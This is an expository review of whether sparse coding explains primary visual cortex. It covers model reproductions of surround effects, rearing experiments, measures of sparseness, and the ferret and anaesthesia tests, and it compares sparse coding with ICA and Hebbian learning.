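Competition between units should appear when the stimulus is strong and complex enough to activate many of them at once. Physiologists have long known of effects, which they call nonclassical, that a map of the receptive field does not explain. For example, a pattern around the field may have no effect alone but change the cell's response to a pattern inside it. Physiologists have usually explained these effects one at a time.

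Zhu and Rozell asked how many of them a single sparse coding model would produce. They used the 1996 learning rule to learn a dictionary from natural scenes, but made it four times overcomplete. To make the units compete more like neurons, they gave each unit an internal state, comparable to a neuron's membrane voltage, and the unit produced output only when this state exceeded a threshold. They then chose 72 units with well-localized receptive fields and repeated published physiology experiments on them, copying the stimuli and data analysis as closely as they could.

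End-stopping, in which a cell responds less to a long bar than to a short one, is the easiest effect to follow. A short bar is best described by the unit whose field it fills. As the bar grows past that field, the unit's own filter response levels off, but inhibition keeps increasing. The inhibition comes mostly from units whose fields overlap the first unit's field and lie along the same line, because these now describe the bar better. This is the same explaining away as in the two-pixel dictionary.

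The model also showed surround suppression, in which a patch of stripes that extends beyond a unit's receptive field evokes a weaker response than a smaller patch. As in recorded cells, the suppression was strongest when the surrounding stripes ran at the unit's preferred angle, probably because the units that respond to those stripes overlap most with the target unit. A unit's preferred patch size was also larger at low contrast, perhaps because competing units were then less active.

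Another of the effects is that selectivity for angle stays nearly the same as contrast rises, both in real cells and in the model's units. This counts against a fixed filter followed by a threshold. Raising the contrast would strengthen the filter's response to every angle, so more angles would exceed the threshold and the cell would become less selective.

For several effects, physiologists had measured whole populations of cells, which allows a comparison of sizes:

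| Measure | Recorded cells | Model units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in surround suppression between low and high contrast | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Preferred patch size at low contrast, relative to high contrast | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| Response with the most favourable surround, relative to none (high contrast; low contrast) | 1.44; 1.71 | 1.15; 1.31 |
| Response to preferred stripes with crossing stripes added, relative to preferred stripes alone (low contrast; high contrast) | 0.11; 0.71 | 0.59; 0.95 |

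The model's effects are in the right direction in every row, but they are too small in the last three. In the last row, crossing stripes at low contrast remove 89% of the response in cats but only 41% in the model. Zhu and Rozell suspect the effects are too small mainly because the model leaves out the way real cells' responses level off as contrast rises. They also point out that other laboratories defined the change in patch size differently, and that physiologists may have recorded an unrepresentative sample of cells.

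This comes closer to a prediction than the work on shapes. No data on nonclassical effects went into the dictionary, and Zhu and Rozell tuned the remaining parameters once and kept them fixed for all the main experiments. The strongest argument for sparse coding as an account of V1 is that one objective and one dictionary produce so many effects, most of which have their own literature and proposed mechanism. In *A sparse coding model of V1 produces surround suppression effects*, Del Giorno, Zhu and Rozell (2013) extended the result from stripes to natural movies. A wider view again reduced the units' activity and made it sparser, as it does in recordings.

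Two details weaken the argument. The first is that the model's agreement with V1 depends on the network's speed as well as on the objective. For moving stripes, the network had 25 computing steps per frame, equivalent to about a thirtieth of a second, so it tracked the best description only approximately. Zhu and Rozell report that giving it more steps, solving the problem exactly or raising the penalty often produced similar effects in single units, but these effects were too strong to match the recorded populations. The network that best matched V1 therefore didn't finish the optimisation. This may be realistic, since neurons are slow and scenes change.

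The second is the model's flexibility. Some laboratories have reported many more strongly suppressed cells than others, and Zhu and Rozell could also reproduce those results by changing the parameters. They speculate that the settings reflect differences in species or anaesthesia. A model that can match both of two conflicting results gets little support from either until somebody derives the right setting from, for example, the depth of anaesthesia. The results also don't establish Exclusivity, because a predictive coding model built for a different purpose had already reproduced most of the same effects, as Zhu and Rozell acknowledge.

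### Growing up with abnormal vision

If V1 adapts its dictionary to what an animal sees, a model should be able to predict how the dictionary changes when the animal sees something different. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, tested this against decades of experiments on cats. They filtered pairs of patches from stereo photographs, one patch for each eye, to imitate six kinds of abnormal rearing. They then trained three learning algorithms on the filtered patches.

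Three of the conditions give the two eyes different input. In one, experimenters cover the eyes in turn, so that they never see at the same time. Between 55% and 91% of cells then reportedly respond to only one eye. In the main model the share was 89%, compared with 17% after normal rearing. In kittens with a squint, the eyes point at different parts of the scene, and around 80% of cells respond to only one eye. When the model simulated a squint, just 2% of its units fell into the most binocular of seven categories. When one eye sees only horizontal contours and the other only vertical ones, cells come to prefer one eye and the orientation that eye saw. The model reproduced this pairing, but just 31% of its units responded to only one eye, a smaller change than most experimenters found.

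Covering one of a kitten's eyes throughout early life leaves V1 almost unresponsive to that eye. In an early experiment by Wiesel and Hubel, only one of 84 cells responded to the covered eye, and in the model no unit responded to that eye more strongly than to the open one. But half an hour a day of normal vision with both eyes is enough for each eye to keep its normal share of the cortex, even if the kitten spends seven hours a day with one eye covered. The brain may not need a special way of favouring normal input to do this, because the model had none and still recovered substantially when only 10% of its training patches showed both eyes a normal scene. Hunt and colleagues suggest that because the model penalises descriptions that aren't sparse enough, it does better by giving some units to even a small share of the input.

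In the last condition, stripe rearing, animals see mostly one orientation. More cells then prefer that orientation, both in the model and in cats. This result is easy to match because the experiments disagree widely about the size of the effect. One laboratory found about 60% more cortex devoted to the orientation the animals saw, and another found three to six times as much. In the model, the size of the effect depends on how strongly one filters the images.

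Olshausen and Field did not design sparse coding around these experiments, so most of the agreement counts as prediction, even though the experiments came first. The exception is the 10% of images that Hunt and colleagues left unfiltered for stripe rearing and for the condition with a different orientation in each eye. They included these images because earlier modellers had found that without them the units lost nearly all orientation selectivity and matched the experiments less well. They suggest that the unfiltered images may stand in for structure that V1 already has when the eyes open, but say that this needs more work. V1 does have such structure, even in animals that grow up in the dark, and the models start without it.

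The rearing results support a claim about learning, not one about sparse inference. Independent component analysis, one of the three algorithms, computes its coefficients with fixed filters and has no competition between units. It followed the other two in nearly every condition, so the results cannot show that V1 searches for a sparse description of each image. (The agreement between the algorithms also bears on Exclusivity.)

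Hunt and colleagues then designed a rearing experiment whose result was not yet known. An animal would see mostly computer-generated noise in which each pixel varies independently. Most pixels would be close to grey and a few extremely light or dark, with a distribution similar to that of the coefficients in a sparse code of natural scenes. When the training input was half this noise and half natural scenes, the main model developed receptive fields that covered only a few pixels. With more noise, its units lost almost all orientation selectivity. Noise with a bell-shaped or flat distribution had a much weaker effect.

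The comparison between kinds of noise would make the experiment informative. Hunt and colleagues equalised the mean and variance of the three kinds, and none of them has correlations between pairs of pixels. If sparse noise changed an animal's cortex much more than bell-shaped noise did, the developing cortex must respond to sparseness itself, or to something closely tied to it. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that V1 is not that malleable. The prediction is also narrow, because the model predicts far less influence from stimuli much sparser than natural scenes, such as the random spots an earlier group used when raising animals.

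### The missing 85%

All of these comparisons use cells that physiologists managed to record and stimuli they chose to show. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) describes the model that most physiologists then accepted for such cells. This model passes the image through a linear filter, sets negative outputs to zero and squares the rest, then divides the result by the activity of neighbouring cells. In the same year, Olshausen and Field estimated that this standard model leaves about 85% of V1's function unexplained.

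The estimate of how much of V1 is explained is the product of two quantities. The first is the share of V1 neurons that experiments have adequately sampled. Olshausen's 2004 slides, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, list three groups of cells that experimenters miss: 5–10% because their electrical signals are too small, 5–10% because they seem not to respond to visual stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fire. Allowing for overlap, he gives what he calls a generous estimate that 40% of the population has been sampled properly. The second quantity is the share of the variation in the sampled cells' responses to natural scenes that the models explain, which was 30–40%. Multiplying the two gives 12–16%, which leaves roughly 85% unexplained.

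The 15% estimate depends heavily on counting the unsampled cells as completely unexplained. If they behave like the sampled cells, the standard model would cover 30 to 40% of V1. Nobody knew in 2005 how they behave, so the unexplained 85% is best read as a measure of how little physiologists had checked.

The first of five problems that Olshausen and Field identified was biased sampling. An experimenter who lowers an electrode into the cortex notices the cells that fire often. But estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that the average cortical neuron fires only around once a second, so the busy cells in published samples are probably not typical. The same problem affects Resemblance, because Ringach's benchmark consists of cells found with electrodes. A dictionary that matched it perfectly might still match an unrepresentative part of V1. A sparse code would make the bias worse, since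 most of its units are silent most of the time.

The second problem is the choice of stimuli. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 grey levels has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so experimenters can test only a tiny fraction of them, and they usually choose spots, bars and stripes. If V1 were linear, its responses to these would determine its response to every other image. But V1 is nonlinear, so results with stripes may not carry over to natural scenes such as a forest.

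The third is a bias in theories. Publishing and career incentives favor tidy stories, so researchers tend to show where a theory works and not where it fails. Olshausen and Field suspected that even the division into simple and complex cells might partly reflect how people had looked at the data. The warning also applies to sparse coding, which became well known for explaining the tidiest facts about V1.

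The fourth problem is that cells depend on one another. Olshausen and Field attributed 60–80% of the variation in the responses of a typical cell in V1's input layer to other V1 cells and to sources other than the geniculate nucleus. The fifth, which they called ecological deviance, is that the standard model predicts responses to natural scenes poorly. For cells in the geniculate nucleus, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of activity, and its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts. For V1 cells watching natural movies, the models missed some bursts and predicted others that did not occur. Olshausen and Field concluded that describing one V1 neuron would require accounting for what its neighbours are doing at the same time.

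Sparse inference is a proposal of this kind, and Olshausen offers it as an idea of what the missing 85% does. The estimate therefore counts against fixed filters but not against sparse coding. It doesn't support sparse coding either, because a gap in one theory is not evidence for another. For that, sparse coding would have to predict the responses that the standard model misses.

### Predicting responses to natural images

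Carandini and colleagues propose a demanding test of understanding: a model should predict how a cell responds to any stimulus, including natural ones. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict all the variation. Models are therefore usually scored on the percentage they predict of the explainable variance, which is the part a perfect model could predict, using data that was not used to fit them.

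In 2005, the best estimate of how much of V1's responses a model could explain during simulated natural vision was about 40%. The model calculated the image's energy at each orientation and stripe width, then added these up with weights fitted to each cell. Preliminary work with the same kind of model gave about 10% in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. These figures describe the models of that time, and no one had yet tested a V1 model that combined most of the known nonlinear effects.

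The eight neuroscientists who wrote the review disagreed about what the scores meant. David Tolhurst, who wrote the part on simple cells, was fairly satisfied with them. When his group flashed 500 photographs at ferrets, a purely linear model's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the responses of the best-predicted cell, and no photograph produced an astonishing exception. He thought the nonlinear effects changed the size of a cell's response but not what the cell responds to. Olshausen, who wrote the part on what remains unknown, thought the models failed in a qualitative way that small corrections would not fix. The disagreement comes partly from the stimuli, since still photographs give a model fewer opportunities to fail than movies do.

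Later modellers have used deep networks, which pass the image through several layers of filters and fit many of the weights to recordings. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019) tests whether sparse coding helps such networks predict responses in macaque V1. Networks whose first layer used patterns from a sparse code predicted responses much better than networks that started from Gabor functions. The advantage was larger for neurons that earlier tests had found to prefer complex patterns. This is good evidence for Resemblance, because it suggests that a sparse dictionary contains shapes that matter in V1 and that the Gabor description leaves out. It is weaker evidence for Realisation, because a network can use the shapes as ordinary filters, without making them compete to describe the image.

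A model can predict responses better without explaining them better. Suppose someone recorded the third unit of the two-pixel dictionary and trained a large, flexible network on thousands of its responses. The network would learn that the response drops when light moves from one pixel to the other, so it would predict the responses better than any fixed filter. But it need not contain competing units or a penalty on activity, and nobody could learn from its weights why the response drops. It would be like the cash register with a table of totals. Carandini and colleagues note that in very flexible models, the receptive field may be spread over so many weights that nobody can read it off directly.

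A model with the right principle can also score badly. Zhu and Rozell's units share a dictionary learned from photographs rather than fitted to individual neurons. A model with hundreds of weights fitted to each cell therefore has an advantage over theirs, even if V1 does perform sparse inference. Zhu and Rozell compared populations of units with populations of cells, so their results don't include a percentage comparable to the 40%.

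A fairer test would score models on stimuli unlike those used to fit them. Flexible models can fail such a test. Carandini and colleagues describe filters estimated from V1 responses to one class of stimuli, such as random stripes, that predicted responses to that class better than responses to another, such as natural movies. They also describe how Valerio Mante avoided this problem in the geniculate nucleus. He estimated nearly all of his model's parameters from responses to stripes, fixed them, and then tested the model on film from a camera on the head of a cat walking through a forest and on scenes from Disney's *Tarzan*. It predicted the responses better than a linear model with the same two free parameters. For V1, one could likewise fix the dictionary and the penalty in advance, then compare sparse inference with a bank of fixed filters on images for which the two predict different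 responses.

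## Being sparse and being optimised for sparseness

Sparse coding predicts how active V1 is as well as the shapes of its receptive fields, so physiologists can test it by measuring how many neurons respond to a natural scene, and how strongly. Most recordings show that few neurons respond strongly at any moment. This sparse activity does not establish that V1 is optimised for sparseness, because activity can be sparse even when sparseness is not the objective. For example, a bank of fixed filters with high thresholds would be inactive most of the time because strong matches are rare.

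Experiments on growing animals can test accounts of how the dictionary is learned, while experiments that disturb an adult cortex can test accounts of how the coefficients are inferred.

### Three measures of sparseness

Population sparseness is the degree to which one stimulus activates only a few of the neurons. Lifetime sparseness is the degree to which one neuron responds to only a few of the stimuli. Physiologists often compute both with a formula that Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced and later researchers rescaled:

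S = [1 − (Σ rᵢ/N)² / (Σ rᵢ²/N)] / (1 − 1/N)

For population sparseness, rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i in response to one image, and N is the number of neurons. For lifetime sparseness, rᵢ is a single neuron's response to image i, and N is the number of images. The formula compares the square of the average rate with the average of the squared rates. These are equal when all the rates are equal, which gives S = 0. When only one rate is above zero, the average of the squares is N times the square of the average, which gives S = 1.

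The table applies the formula to three populations of four neurons, each with an average of 2 spikes per second. In the second row, the square of the average is 4 and the average of the squares is 5.5, so S = (1 − 4/5.5)/0.75, or about 0.36.

| Firing rates | S | S with 1 spike per second added to each neuron | S with 1 spike per second removed from each active neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
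| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling every rate leaves S unchanged, but adding or subtracting a constant can change it greatly. The last column imitates uniform inhibition, which raises S from 0.36 to 0.80 in the second row without any competition between neurons to explain the image.

Spontaneous firing acts like the added constant. Rolls and Tovee (1995) showed 68 images to neurons in the temporal visual cortex and computed an index that uses the opposite scale, where 1 is the densest possible code. The average was 0.65 for the raw firing rates and 0.33 after they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate.

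Activity sparseness is a simpler measure, equal to 1 − n/N, where n is the number of neurons that fire above some threshold. With a threshold of 3 spikes per second, it is 0.75 for the first two rows of the table. For the third row it is 1, the highest possible value, because no neuron reaches the threshold, even though S is 0 for that row.

Lifetime and population sparseness can differ just as completely. Suppose one neuron fires equally to every image and the rest stay silent. Population sparseness is then 1, the maximum, for every image, but the active neuron's lifetime sparseness is 0 (for the silent neurons it is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero). The activity of this cortex would carry no information about what the animal is looking at. Suppose instead that all the neurons respond equally to one image and to nothing else. Each neuron then has a lifetime sparseness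 of 1, but the population sparseness for that image is 0.

Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) point out in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness agree if the neurons are statistically independent, which real neurons are not. The researchers also connect the two measures to different benefits. Lifetime sparseness is related to how much energy a set of neurons uses, while an efficient code needs different images to activate small and distinct groups of neurons. Barlow's later argument about learning also depends on the groups being distinct, so high population sparseness alone would not satisfy it.

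### How sparse V1 is

*Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (Vinje and Gallant, 2000) reports recordings from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys watched films that imitated what a neuron receives when a monkey's eyes move around a photograph. In some films the picture filled only the neuron's receptive field, and in others it was two, three or four times as wide. Average lifetime sparseness was 41% for the smallest size and rose to 52%, 61% and 62% as the picture grew. Responses also became less similar across neurons.

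Sparse inference predicts this increase, because a wider picture activates more competing units. But uniform inhibition from the surround would also produce it, as the last column of the table shows. Vinje and Gallant concluded that V1 uses a sparse code matched to the structure of natural scenes. One of their own controls counts against such a match, because in 22 neurons, random sequences of gratings gave sparseness values that did not differ significantly from those for natural films. Their evidence for a sparse population code is also indirect, since they pooled neurons from separate recording sessions instead of recording many neurons' responses to the same image at once.

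Calcium imaging records hundreds of neurons at once by detecting a fluorescent signal that increases when a neuron fires. Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, used it in mice, most of them anaesthetised. About 85% of the neurons responded to natural images, but a typical image activated only 2.5%. Two images had about 5% of their responsive neurons in common, so different images activated different small groups.

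The population sparseness in the same recordings was only 0.36. It would have been about 0.97 if 2.5% of the neurons had responded equally and the others not at all. The measured value is presumably much lower because the formula includes the many responses too weak to pass Yoshida and Ohki's test for a response.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, report a still lower percentage of active neurons. They showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques while recording from about 1,000 neurons in each. On average, an image drove about 0.5% of the neurons above half their own highest response. This criterion depends on the number of images, because showing more images can raise a neuron's highest response but never lower it.

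Tang and colleagues also found that the average neuron responded this strongly to about 0.5% of the images. This figure has to agree with the average percentage of neurons that responded strongly to an image, because in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each image, both are the percentage of entries that record a strong response. Tang and colleagues instead took the agreement as a sign that lifetime and population sparseness go together.

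Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) found a less uniform picture in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, also in macaques. They trained a deep network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to estimate how the neuron would respond to 1.2 million photographs. They then computed the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses, which is high when a few images evoke much stronger responses than the rest.

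The neurons formed a continuum from sparse to non-sparse in both areas. Karantzas and colleagues set the cutoff at a skewness of 2, the value for an exponential distribution of firing rates (which has an S of 0.5), and stress that they did so only for convenience. Many neurons fell below the cutoff. These tended to fire even when the screen was grey, and images could lower their firing rate as well as raise it. Some features reliably excited such a neuron, and others reliably suppressed it. The team found a similar continuum in mice.

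The skewness values for individual neurons are rough, because in V1 the predicted values correlated at only 0.54 with those from recorded responses. But the main finding fits badly with the idea that each V1 neuron stays silent until its own pattern appears. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that the population could still be sparse if different neurons are active for different images. This is possible only to a limited extent, because if a typical neuron is active for half of all images, half of the neurons must be active for a typical image.

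### Why a sparseness value needs a comparison

Figures such as 62%, 0.36 and 0.5% need not conflict, because they come from different measures, criteria and species. Even within one experiment, the value depends on choices that have little to do with coding. Vinje and Gallant's 62% fell to 45% when they averaged the responses within each simulated pause of the eyes instead of using single film frames.

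A more basic problem is that nobody knows what sparseness value to expect. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (2011) notes that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse the cortex is. The theory has no standard either, because modellers choose the penalty λ, and a different λ gives a different level of sparseness. Even 0.9 could therefore be below what an optimised V1 would reach, while 0.4 could be above what selective filters produce without any optimisation.

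A simpler model's prediction for the same neurons and images could serve as a reference value. Yoshida and Ohki found that responses in their mice were sparser than a linear model predicted. This rules out purely linear filters, but few physiologists believed in those. To improve the predictions, they passed the output of each neuron's linear filter through a fitted curve that weakened small responses and strengthened large ones. Such a curve makes responses sparser without any competition between neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately.

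Another option is to compare the cortex with itself under different conditions. Many measurement problems then matter less, provided they affect all the conditions equally. Berkes and colleagues took this approach, and their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether V1 is optimised for sparseness.

### Growing ferrets and anaesthetised rats

Berkes and colleagues derived two predictions from sparse coding: V1 activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience, and it should be sparsest when the animal is alert.

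Sparseness should rise during learning because the dictionary adapts to natural images, which should then need fewer active units. Sparse coding does not directly maximise S or activity sparseness, so Berkes and colleagues tested this expectation with a model of 48 units trained on small patches of photographs. Its prior resembled that of the 1996 model, but its units fired at random, with probabilities that depended on how plausible each description of the image was. Lifetime, population and activity sparseness all rose steadily during learning.

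Berkes and colleagues then analysed recordings from 15 awake ferrets, aged from 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, when ferrets are adults. Each ferret watched scenes from the trailer for *The Matrix* while 16 electrodes recorded from V1. All three measures fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness. The neurons also became more dependent on one another (a rank correlation of 0.73), which the team thinks explains the fall in population sparseness.

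The second prediction concerns explaining away, which requires signals between the units. In the two-pixel dictionary, sparse inference gave the coefficients 0, 0 and 1.21 for the input (1, 1), and S was 1. If the units no longer inhibit one another, each responds to the whole input, reduced only by the penalty of 0.2. The coefficients become 0.8, 0.8 and 1.21, and S drops to 0.06. Berkes and colleagues weakened the connections between units in their trained model, and all three measures fell again.

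They argued that anaesthesia does something similar to a real cortex. In earlier studies, neurons in anaesthetised animals kept their selectivity for orientation and direction of motion but lost effects that depend on signals from within the cortex. Low doses of the gas isoflurane seem to disrupt these signals while leaving the input to the cortex mostly intact. If V1 relies on competition to keep its activity sparse, isoflurane should make that activity denser.

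The recordings came from 39 units in three adult rats, which watched a film of a walk through the woods while awake and at four depths of anaesthesia. All three measures rose with the dose. To check that visual signals still reached the cortex, Berkes and colleagues also showed the rats a flashing screen. Responses and background activity both weakened under anaesthesia, but the ratio between them did not change significantly.

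Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 does not actively optimise sparseness. They think the high sparseness reported in earlier studies was probably a side effect of neurons being selective, or an overestimate caused by anaesthesia.

Most of the electrodes Berkes and colleagues used picked up several neurons at once, which makes activity look less sparse than it is. They reply that this doesn't matter for comparisons between conditions, which is true if, at every age, an electrode picks up about the same number of neurons and those neurons are about as similar to each other. The comparison across depths of anaesthesia is safer in this respect because it uses the same animals.

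### Less sparse, but still learning a sparse code

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied to the ferret result in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*. They argued that the first prediction does not follow from sparse coding, because whether activity becomes sparser depends on how sparse it was at the start.

Zylberberg and DeWeese ran most of their simulations with SAILnet, a network of spiking neurons that inhibit one another and adjust their thresholds to keep a target firing rate. To imitate the ferret recordings, they measured sparseness from the summed activity of groups of eight neurons. In one simulation, the neurons began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so they hardly fired at first. As the thresholds came down, all three sparseness measures fell. In another, thresholds and inhibition began low, and all three measures rose.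 Both networks ended with similar levels of sparseness, and their receptive fields matched a set of 250 from macaques equally well.

They got the same two trends from Olshausen and Field's own published program by changing only the size of the random elements it started with. A short dictionary element needs a large coefficient, which the penalty discourages. With the absolute-value penalty and λ = 0.2, an element of length 0.1 has a coefficient of zero even for a patch of length 1 with exactly the same shape, because its drive of 0.1 is less than λ. Activity therefore starts out very sparse when the elements are short, and becomes denser as learning lengthens them.

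A model can learn sparse codes and V1-like receptive fields while its activity becomes less sparse, so the same could be happening in the ferrets' V1. The ferret results are therefore compatible with sparse coding's claim that V1 ends up with a code that balances accuracy against activity, but they contradict the simpler idea that sparseness rises steadily during development.

If sparse coding allows sparseness to rise or fall with age, neither trend can count for or against the theory until someone measures the starting state. Zylberberg and DeWeese agree that such trends are "not very informative" about what a network optimises. The final level of sparseness doesn't test the theory either, because it depends on a value the modeller sets, either SAILnet's target firing rate or the older program's penalty.

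The theory could become testable again if physiologists measured thresholds and inhibition in young animals and put those values into the model. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* (Pecka, Han and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in anaesthetised mice, extending a film beyond the receptive field reduced firing by 35% just after their eyes opened and by 72% at older ages. This kind of inhibition therefore seems to start weak, whereas the SAILnet simulation that matched the ferrets started with strong inhibition. But mice may differ from ferrets, the simulation also relied on high thresholds, and suppression from the surround is only one form of inhibition between V1 neurons.

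Pecka and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that experience does push V1 towards sparseness. In the older mice, a natural surround raised lifetime sparseness by 7.5%, and a scrambled surround with the same contrast and spatial frequencies raised it by 3.7%. The effects of the two surrounds did not differ significantly in the young mice, or in older mice that had grown up in the dark. Experience seems to help V1 use the structure of natural scenes to respond more selectively. This is compatible with the ferret result, because a surround can add more sparseness in older animals even if their overall sparseness is lower.

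V1 can also become sparser in adulthood. Homann, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex*, showed awake mice the same four artificial images for about an hour a day. Over six days, population sparseness rose, because weak responses shrank while the strongest stayed about the same. Seeing four images thousands of times is very different from ordinary visual experience, so the change may be habituation rather than dictionary learning.

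Zylberberg and DeWeese also leave one part of the ferret data unexplained. Learning in SAILnet's inhibitory connections reduces correlations between neurons, but the ferrets' neurons became more dependent on one another with age. They acknowledge that growing correlations in V1 conflict with the usual arguments for efficient coding.

### Whether anaesthesia is a fair test

The reply does not address the anaesthesia result. Starting states matter when a network learns, but Berkes and colleagues compared the same cortex in adult rats awake and under anaesthesia, with no period of development in between. Zylberberg and DeWeese say only that differences between awake and anaesthetised V1 "may pose additional challenges" for sparse coding.

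It is also doubtful that the result refutes sparse inference because the prediction assumes that isoflurane mainly weakens the signals between cortical neurons. Berkes and colleagues cite a study reporting that such gases also strengthen inhibition and strongly reduce firing in the cortex. Weaker signals would reduce competition between neurons and make activity denser, while stronger general inhibition would make it sparser, as in the last column of the table. Sparse coding does not predict which effect would be larger if both happened at once.

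The drop in firing also affects the measurement, because even a neuron with no selectivity looks sparser when it fires less. Suppose a neuron does not respond to the film and fires at random, with an average of m spikes in each 25-millisecond bin. Its spike count varies from bin to bin by chance, and over a long recording its lifetime sparseness is about 1/(1 + m). That is 0.5 if m is 1, and 0.8 if m is 0.25.

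Berkes and colleagues note that multiplying all firing rates by a constant leaves S unchanged. This holds for the underlying rates but not for spike counts in short bins. Averaging over many showings of the film would reduce the problem, but the film lasted two minutes and they recorded for only two or three minutes in each condition. When most bins contain zero or one spike, activity sparseness also depends largely on how often the neurons fire. The ferret result could have the same weakness if V1 neurons fire more as ferrets grow up.

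These objections make the rat data weak evidence against sparse inference, but not evidence for it. Comparing states in which no drug acts on the cortex would be more informative. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022) compares responses after an animal moves its eyes to a new part of a picture (active vision) with responses after a picture appears on the screen (passive vision). Lifetime sparseness was higher during active vision in the upper layers of V1, which fits the prediction that V1 is sparsest when the animal is using it normally. The other layers showed no significant difference.

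## Different objectives that yield the same receptive fields

Olshausen and Field wrote in 1996 that their result "simply reflects" the structure of natural images, and they thought other algorithms might reach it too. Both remarks count against Exclusivity, the premise that a different objective would not have produced the resemblance to V1. If the structure comes from the images, a method with a different purpose might also find it.

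Underdetermination means that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. The objective is underdetermined if units trained for different goals end up with the same receptive fields. The algorithm is underdetermined if different procedures would produce those fields, as with the cash registers that print the same totals. Exclusivity concerns the objective, and Realisation concerns the algorithm. The dictionary is underdetermined if several dictionaries describe the same images equally well. The one a program finds would then depend on accidents such as its random starting patterns. This would weaken Resemblance, since there would be no single dictionary to compare with V1.

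### Other routes to an edge detector

The closest alternative to sparse coding is independent component analysis, which aims for statistically independent outputs. In *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, Bell and Sejnowski applied it to 12-by-12-pixel patches from four photographs of trees and leaves. Like Olshausen and Field, they assumed that a patch x is a weighted sum of patterns. But they looked for a matrix W of fixed filters that recovers the weights in a single step, as u = Wx.

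Making the outputs uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, requires only that

WᵀW = ⟨xxᵀ⟩⁻¹

where the angle brackets stand for an average over patches. This condition leaves the filters wide open. If W satisfies it, so does RW for any rotation R, because the rotation cancels out in the product. Principal components, suitably rescaled, satisfy it with waves that cover the whole patch. So do the filters of a common method of whitening, in which each filter responds to one pixel and subtracts its surroundings. (Whitening means transforming images so that their pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance.)

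Independence is a much stronger requirement than decorrelation. To make the outputs more independent, Bell and Sejnowski passed each one through an S-shaped curve and adjusted the filter matrix W to maximise the joint entropy of the results, which is high when all combinations of values occur about equally often. Their objective contained no reconstruction error and no explicit penalty on activity.

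Bell and Sejnowski classed 106 of the 144 filters as oriented and 37 as small checkerboards, and the last one measured average brightness. The kurtosis of the outputs averaged 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for the whitening filters, on a scale where a Gaussian distribution scores zero. The search for independence therefore also produced the sparsest outputs. The patterns that went with these filters were oriented but, unlike those in the 1996 dictionary, not localized. When Bell and Sejnowski repeated the analysis on Olshausen's filtered photographs, however, they got localized Gabor patches at several scales, so part of the difference came from preprocessing.

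Several other methods lead to similar filters. K-means clustering groups image patches and represents each group by its average, and on whitened patches these averages tend to look like edges. In *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics*, a network that learns a probability distribution over image patches developed filters fairly similar to those of independent component analysis. In *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*, Savin, Joshi and Triesch (2010) simulated a single spiking neuron with several forms of plasticity. The neuron developed an oriented receptive field after exposure to natural images.

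Networks that learn to classify images also develop such filters. AlexNet was trained to name the objects in photographs, and the filters in its first layer are localized even though its training included no explicit term for sparseness. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) looked for the cause in a much simpler task devised by Ingrosso and Goldt. A small network has to distinguish two kinds of artificial signals that differ in how far the correlations between pixels extend.

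Lufkin and colleagues derived an equation for the early learning of one neuron in this task. One of its two terms, which depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, limits the size of the weights. The other, which also depends on the distribution of values at a single pixel, determines whether the weights become concentrated in one place. The weights do so when the pixels take only the values +1 and −1, but not when the values are Gaussian. So a neuron can acquire a localized field just by learning to give the right label. The analysis does not explain orientation, though, and the artificial signals are much simpler than photographs.

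*On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) builds on a theory that derives idealized receptive fields mathematically, without training images. The paper presents this theory as compatible with sparse coding, but the theory is another way to arrive at V1-like fields without aiming for sparseness. It also complicates the view that model fields resemble those in V1 only because of what photographs are like.

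### One learning rule behind many models

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explained much of this agreement by showing that many of the models share a learning rule. In Hebbian learning, the change in a synapse depends on the activity of the neurons on both sides of it. Suppose a neuron receives the input x through weights w, so that its total input is u = wᵀx. It fires at a rate y = g(u), and each weight changes in proportion to its own input times some function h of the firing rate:

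Δw ∝ x h(y) = x f(u), where f(u) = h(g(u))

The weights a neuron learns depend only on the combined function f. A neuron with a firing threshold and linear plasticity therefore learns the same weights as one with no firing threshold whose plasticity has the threshold instead. If the length of the weight vector w stays fixed, the rule moves w towards a maximum of the average of F(u), where F is the integral of f.

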